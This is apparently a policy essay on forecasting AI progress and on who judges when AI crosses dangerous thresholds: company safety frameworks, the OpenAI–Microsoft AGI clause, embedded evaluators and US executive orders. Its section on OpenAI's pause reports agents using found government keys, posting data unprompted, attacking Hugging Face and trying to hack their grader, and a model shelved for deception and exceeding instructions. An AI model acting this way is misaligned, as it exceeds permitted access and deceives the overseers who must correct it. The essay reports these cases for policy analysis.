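Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the panel, so the typical forecasts for the two tests were even further off. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone could have forecast well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario was also among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described.

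This record is limited because Todd was scoring his own forecasts among others, and because several questions concern mathematics and programming, where a single advance could make many forecasts wrong at once. The last row also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because forecasters correctly predicted that two years of fast progress would leave most of the economy much as it was.

The premise that people will notice in time depends more on the direction of forecasting errors than on their size. Todd expected AI to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030. Officials who relied on his forecast and scheduled new rules for 2029 would have been about three years late.

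One of Todd's explanations suggests such mistakes will recur. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Suppose a score starts at 1 per cent and doubles every six months. After 18 months it is only 8 per cent, and most people would still call the AI bad at the task. After another 18 months it is 64 per cent. Progress has been steady, but anyone who waited for an impressive score would have had little warning.

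Computer security is one test of how much time people get to prepare. By the end of May 2026, less than two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to make similar models widely available. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes a report on the letter that lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also said AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Several signatories sell AI or security services and would gain if customers hurried to buy them.

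People noticed this change fairly early, but the rules were harder to change. As of their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan had not seen concrete action from the US federal government even on measures that both camps support, such as audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies so often act late. While a technology is new, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, by the time planners understood what cars did to cities, millions of people had bought homes they could not live in without a car.

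AI is moving towards the same position. Each year more firms reorganise their work around it, and investors have more money in data centres that will lose value if development stops. Some features of AI also make it especially hard to manage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies have had more trouble managing technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, and risks that depend strongly on how people respond to an innovation. Both descriptions fit general-purpose AI.

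Collingridge's dilemma is a reason not to wait for proof of harm, but it also implies that people who want early restrictions can't yet show that the restrictions are necessary. Sollie argues in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* that it is not a true dilemma and that an ethics of technology can adequately address both sides of the problem. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later, rather than rely on better forecasts. He also advised them to keep several technical options open and to favour many small units over a few large ones, which cost too much to abandon.

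This advice distinguishes between kinds of release. A company can switch off a model that proves dangerous if it runs only on the company's servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The advice also applies to regulation. A legislature can give a testing requirement an expiry date, but a licensing authority may be hard to abolish once large companies rely on it to keep out competitors.

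### The case for carrying on

The most persuasive defence of continued development does not assume that anyone will predict the transition. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommend resilience, so that society can cope with unforeseen effects. They add that drastic restrictions would do serious damage if AI turned out to be normal.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, the main techniques are widely known, and they think openly available models are only months behind the best. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore need ever stronger powers, first over the release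 of models and eventually over the publication of research. One leaked model or one cheaper training method could defeat a policy that relied on scarcity. And if only a few companies were allowed to build advanced models, only their researchers would have the access needed to study the models' safety.

Governments have overreacted to digital technology before. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

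Resilience measures work at the points where harm would occur. To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They can also pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, which have little capacity to defend themselves.

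Governments have done little to build this defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of local organisations have to act on the warnings they receive. It is much easier for a president to give orders to a few companies. But until governments make the investment, continuing under ordinary rules means developing stronger AI without the protection that is supposed to make this safe. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also told policymakers to become better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changed, so they want governments to do more than continue under ordinary rules.

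OpenAI adds an argument for gradual release in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. The company writes that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap and now expects a series of ever more useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one, and society can get used to AI gradually. The argument doesn't depend on AI remaining ordinary. OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world afterwards would probably differ more from today's than today's does from the world of the 1500s.

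Gradual release has worked reasonably well so far, but people disagree about what its history shows. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over several months. In 2025 it described this as outsized caution from the days when it expected a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed because he thought the release of GPT-2 had itself been gradual deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He also objected to requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company stops releasing models.

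Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that releases a model every six months roughly triples the horizon each time. To keep the changes between models as small as they used to be, it would have to release models more often as progress accelerated, which would leave less time to learn from each one.

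Mowshowitz supports gradual release for present models, with proper precautions, but rejects three assumptions he finds in OpenAI's case. The first is that AI will remain a mere tool. He expects competition to push companies into removing human supervisors wherever they slow the work down, even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. The second is that property, basic rights and people's role in the economy will survive roughly as they are. The third is that change will not be abrupt. He thinks precautions that work for one model may fail for the next, and that this is likely to happen just as the model becomes capable enough for the failure to matter.

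The last objection matters most for policy, because experience with one system helps predict the next only if the two behave alike. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Mowshowitz concludes that gradual release is good only if a company uses it partly to decide when to stop. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview meets that standard better than a routine launch would, because the company examined what the model could do and then limited who could use it.

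### How likely a transition has to be

Even if AI is probably ordinary, that can be a poor reason to reject a precaution. If a precaution would fully prevent the loss *M* from a missed crossing, and a false alarm would cause a loss *F*, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of a crossing, *p*, is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). When *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10 per cent. A minister who is 85 per cent sure that AI will stay ordinary should still take the precaution, because the remaining 15 per cent is above the threshold.

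Different measures have different thresholds, and few would prevent the whole loss. The costs in the next table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Measure | Cost if AI is ordinary | Loss prevented if AI is transformative | Probability needed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and incident reports | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Licences for large training runs | 100 | 300 | 25 |
| A halt | 500 | 500 | 50 |

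On these figures, someone who puts the probability at 15 per cent should support the tests and oppose both licences and a halt. A government can choose any of these three policies without first settling whether AI is ordinary.

The chance that AI crosses the line also depends on the period considered. Suppose each new generation of models has a 2 per cent chance of being the one that crosses it. No single generation reaches a 10 per cent threshold, but the chance that at least one of the next six will cross is about 11 per cent. The higher figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to fund an inspectorate, because a government pays most of the cost once and the inspectorate can then examine all six generations. If the government judged each generation separately, it would see the inspectorate as a waste of money each time.

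Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any number on *p*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has comparable cases or a precise model for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If the threshold were 10 per cent, an expert who says 0.5 per cent and one who says 50 per cent would give a minister opposite advice, and the minister would have no good way to choose between them.

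The harm a policy would prevent is just as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation might make catastrophes more likely. If it does, no estimate of the risk could justify it, because the policy would add to the expected harm. People also value outcomes differently. Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad will accept almost any precaution, however improbable the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right.

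They compare catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent, and further measurements then settled the question. They argue that research could similarly show whether the danger from misaligned AI is real, so reducing uncertainty should come first. The comparison leaves out that companies are building stronger AI while the research continues, whereas observing YR4 did not bring it any closer.

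Todd's results support distrust of expert probabilities. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, and it did so in 2026. But the errors mostly underestimated AI's abilities, so they are a poor reason to assume the true risk is lower than experts think.

A government that refuses to estimate *p* still has to decide whether to use the tests in the table. If it rejects them, it is acting as if the probability were below about 5 per cent, or as if the tests cost more or prevented less than the table assumes. Officials can use the rule to see which assumptions would justify rejecting the tests, but not to find out whether those assumptions are true.

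### The same conclusion from the opposite premise

People also argue for building more AI because it is not ordinary. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks, and must keep control of the technology's direction. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a proposed "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States to secure its geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival during the transition to superintelligence. The strategy also includes investment in safety and in preparing society for disruption. OpenAI's case for gradual release includes the worry that authoritarian countries will pull ahead if they make better use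 of AGI.

In 2023, O'Shaughnessy warned that belief in imminent superintelligence could push the US government towards more extreme restrictions on China that might do more harm than good.

Companies can argue that if AI is ordinary, they may build it because it is safe enough, and that if it is transformative, they must build it before a rival does. Someone who accepts both arguments will favour building AI regardless of the evidence about whether it is ordinary, so the real disagreement is about rivals.

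The argument about rivals needs its own evidence, because it assumes that a rival would reach superintelligence if the leader slowed down, that the two could not agree to slow down, and that the winner could control what it had built. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it first. The size of the lead also matters. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would gain only a few months because the gap between the leaders and everyone else is short. If the gap is that short, racing ahead would also gain only a few months, unless AI research accelerates so much that a small lead grows.

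Companies have a financial reason to like both arguments. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Anthropic confidentially filed for a share listing on 1 June 2026, about a week after closing a $65 billion funding round, and that both companies were offering customers free use to speed up adoption. Their arguments could still be right, but this financial interest makes it reasonable to ask a company that defends further development which test result or incident would lead it to stop, and to get the answer before it trains the next model.

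## AI companies as the judges

The company that builds a frontier model is usually the first, and often the only one, to decide whether the model is dangerous. Its staff can use the model months before outsiders do, and they run most of the tests. Most of these decisions concern one kind of danger or one release. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is the only known case in which a finding that AGI had arrived would have changed what two companies owed each other.

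### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which planned to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the published terms from then on. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The only public definition of AGI, in OpenAI's Charter, was systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it came with no test. A finding that AGI had arrived would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

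In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete test, which they did not publish. According to documents that OpenAI had given to investors, described by the news site The Information, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft was one of those investors, so the test protected it from losing the technology before its investment was repaid. The test is a poor measure of intelligence, because if a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's systems might no longer be able to earn $100 billion, although they would be as capable as before.

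In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made (OpenAI, 2025). Less now depended on such a declaration, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner. But a verified declaration would still end revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a hypothetical $5 billion a year in shared revenue, declaring AGI a year earlier would save OpenAI about that much.

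The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but under the published terms it had no role until OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the panel would never have met.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticizes the companies for publishing no definition, criteria or names of panel members. That year, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

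In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the procedure remained the same. Two months later they announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes from this wording that the AGI clause is dead.

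| Terms | Test of AGI | Who decided | What the terms rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's definition | No outside judge named | An early declaration by OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Not known | Commercial success |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, then an expert panel | A declaration the panel would accept |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing that depends on AGI |

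The panel is not publicly known to have reached a verdict, most likely because OpenAI never asked for one. OpenAI announced no formal declaration of AGI in the six months before its payments to Microsoft stopped depending on one. Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but by then this had no known effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

The companies may have dropped the clause for ordinary commercial reasons, such as making OpenAI easier to invest in. But they had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and after almost seven years with a contract that depended on AGI, they chose calendar dates and a cap instead. Anyone who writes "AGI" into a law should expect the same difficulty.

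### Who decides under a safety framework

Companies' safety frameworks don't use the word. They cover narrower questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The procedure is broadly similar at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees test the model, sometimes with help from outside specialists, and write up the results. Senior staff then decide whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

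Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force that year, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and then informed the board. Neither company's policy let anyone outside the company overrule a decision, and both gave the main say on safety to the chief executive, who also has to answer to investors for revenue.

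Anthropic used its framework in November 2026 to judge the biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.2. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, and it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with this conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

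His doubt is reasonable, because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, which would test whether people could make a new pathogen with the model's help. Testers have to use substitutes, such as difficult virology questions or harmless laboratory work, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. Two careful experts could disagree about the same results. When the evidence is this indirect, it matters a great deal who makes the judgement, and Anthropic would have faced more demanding precautions if it had decided the other way.

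### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

OpenAI made two decisions against its own commercial interest within a few days in September 2026. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, agents found developer keys at the Department of Education and used them to access government data, but obtained only public information. In the other, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site, which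 OpenAI had not confirmed.

It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed the July disclosure that its agents had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. The company therefore decided when the pause began, what would end it and whether that condition had been met.

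Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

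Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. That ability is closely related to the model's fault, because a model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. A threshold for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, might not have stopped this release, because the problem was how the model behaved.

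These decisions are good evidence that a company can act against its short-term interest, and do so faster than any legislature, but weaker evidence that it would give up something very large. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving the model in between cost it weeks of sales from one product. Nobody has yet seen a leading company abandon a whole line of development while its rivals carried on.

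### Amodei's plan to slow down

The heads of both companies now say that decisions like these should follow shared rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

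Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Today's models show them, so he believes an extra year or two to study them would be useful. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

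Amodei gave more detail on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments by the companies;
- compulsory testing and audits;
- evaluators inside the companies;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- control of the overall pace of frontier AI.

He wants the government to be able to block a release, or even a company's internal use of a model, through a defined administrative process. For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

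As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

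*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of how much these measures would slow AI, based on a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. The figures are medians, with wide uncertainty. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this.

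*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This seems at odds with the last figure, but both can be right, because how much a measure sets a company back is a poor guide to how much it improves safety. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay removes almost half of that lead. But its research continues during the delay, and so does everyone else's, so the delay has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

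Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds the 14 days almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow down to 50, but now thinks he should have written 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

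Lifland is more welcoming of the experiment, partly because it lets a company practise a technique it may need later. He disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

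The 14-day rule also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research is meant to increase capability rather than safety. Many projects increase both. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and more capable.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but also set out two principles for limiting superintelligence. They say there should be "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, and that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

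Altman said in an accompanying statement that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes and mocks the statement because Altman runs one of the companies he wants restrained. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a measure. For the first threshold, they would look at whether people are still able to monitor models' behaviour.

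The essay *People must remain in control of the future* does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

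Downes is too harsh about the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. At present, critics usually have to show that a model is dangerous, often without access to it. But if a limit rises with confidence in safety, how strict it is depends on whose confidence counts. If it is the confidence of the developer's chief executive, the proposal adds little to existing safety frameworks.

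| Proposal | Number | Verifier | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period, as law | 60 to 90 days; none for "significantly greater" ability | Government agencies or testers they license, and evaluators inside companies | A government agency |
| Anthropic's voluntary waiting period | 14 days | None named in the promise, though evaluators inside the company could check | Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | None yet | None named | None named |

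### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have started to let outsiders check part of their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own staff. According to Amodei's September essay, such evaluators should verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. A model may behave well in a test even if its training records show that it learned to cheat.

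OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and Transluce, which had reported the apparent attack on the Education Department two months earlier. By choosing Transluce, OpenAI showed some willingness to admit critics.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
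| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

*An update on independent evaluators* sets out Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

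METR has already publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on whether its models had reached the early-warning threshold for automated research. But the redactions, though described as "narrow", hide much of METR's best evidence on how far research at Anthropic has sped up. Readers therefore have to trust METR, as they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR does not sell the models, but other experts still can't check the reasoning.

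Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less authority. A bank examiner works for a public regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but it cannot make the company act on the finding, and it needs the company's consent to be there. Amodei's proposed law would remove the need for consent by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators.

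### Knowledge, money and rivals

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they know the most about their models. Only OpenAI's staff and outsiders they gave access to could have discovered that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, because nobody else had the model. Companies can also act on incomplete evidence without passing a law or winning a court case. OpenAI stopped training within hours in September, while a public authority might have needed months to establish that it had the power to do so.

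The main argument against letting AI companies judge is that they profit from some answers and lose from others. A decision that costs a company money is therefore more credible than one that saves it money. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve a model deserves more trust than Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the higher biology threshold, although Anthropic may well be right. However, caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become more interested in the practice.

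He calls this effect a "race to the top", and the spread of inside evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI within a few weeks is consistent with it. But a White House accord that had urged the whole industry to take similar steps could also explain the spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but thinks it has a serious drawback. To get its rivals to raise their standards, Anthropic tries to stay at the front, which also pushes them to build stronger AI sooner. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the improvement is worth the added pressure.

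Shareholders add to the pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and within weeks the price briefly fell below the $83 offering price. The Straits Times sees the gap between the 60-to-90-day delay that Amodei recommends and the 14-day delay that Anthropic adopted as a sign of this pressure. The shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning he announced the delays, so investors did not obviously object, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer pause.

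Competition is a better explanation for the gap than greed. A law that made every company wait 60 days would leave them in roughly the same order, but a company that waited alone could lose most of a three-month lead. Altman and Brockman say their pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A company can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Putting better people in charge would not solve this problem, because a cautious company that falls behind no longer decides how the most capable models are built.

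Lifland therefore supports giving the government the power to block models. He expects disputed judgements and "many huge problems", but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public. Companies may not be able to solve the problem by private agreement either. Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

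## Governments and legislatures as the judges

A government can force a company to stop training a model, which no outside evaluator or rival company can do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order changes only the name, although it seemed to announce that superintelligence had arrived.

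### A new name for an old definition

The order applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). "Super Intelligence" has the meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

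That definition sets no minimum level of ability. A spam filter makes decisions that influence an inbox, so it now counts as Super Intelligence, as does Epic's unreliable tool for predicting sepsis. A label this broad doesn't help legislators decide whether to act.

The White House did give reasons that concern ability, though nobody tested a model against any standard. The Newsweek report *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's claim that frontier systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. Trump also thought that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In a poll of his followers on Truth Social, his social network, 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

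The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and consider changes to the existing definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a website that tracks the change, gives the deadline as 28 November. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, and on 6 December Giella was still giving the old statutory definition. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he only has to send his proposal to the president.

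Kratsios's main options are to keep the old definition under the new name, which would change nothing of substance, or to add a required level of ability. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the laws behind federal AI research and the work on AI standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a required level limited those laws to superhuman systems, a grant to study ordinary medical software might lose its legal basis. Congress therefore needs one term for the whole technology and another for an extreme level of it, but the White House has given the whole technology the obvious name for the extreme level.

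### What the new name has changed

Agencies have adopted the name unevenly. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, as its main effort on "Super Intelligence", but Giella found four uses of "AI" further down the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) adds that the immigration enforcement agency asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities, and that the National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.

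Lawyers have to be more careful with the new wording. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that a State Department cable extended it to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". A company that reports on one model to both the federal government and California may therefore have to use two names for it.

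The confusion matters because "superintelligence" already meant AI far beyond human ability. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and around the same time Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to ban superintelligence. Someone could consistently hold both of these seemingly opposite positions by welcoming AI in general and opposing superintelligence in the earlier sense. Under the government's usage, the Future of Life Institute's statement against uncontrolled superintelligence would also apply to spam filters.

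Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objects on these grounds. According to Giella, he predicts that Congress will use "SI" only for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) quotes experts on the Pentagon's adoption of the term, some of whom consider it more aspirational than accurate. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. This gives officials a reason to use "SI" to show whose side they are on, which is a poor reason because it has nothing to do with what a machine can do.

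### The NSA's secret benchmark

To determine that AI has crossed a threshold, someone has to choose a condition, compare a system with it and announce the result. An earlier order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), came much closer to this. The order, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for checking frontier models before release.

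Under this scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, develops a benchmark with the federal cybersecurity agency and the Treasury, then uses it to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* (heise) reports that the benchmark is secret, but that a company in the scheme can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.

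Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on its questions, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the benchmark measures anything important or whether the NSA treats companies alike. The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model can break into computers, but it has no special knowledge of whether the model can do most office jobs or run a research programme.

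The formal consequences of being a frontier model are mild. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that a draft from May allowed 90 days, and that both versions rule out compulsory licences or permits. Yet the newsletter Transformer now describes the administration's approach as licensing in all but name. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a Senate bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise what the government already does. If they are right, companies treat government approval as necessary even though no law requires it.

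### The White House accord

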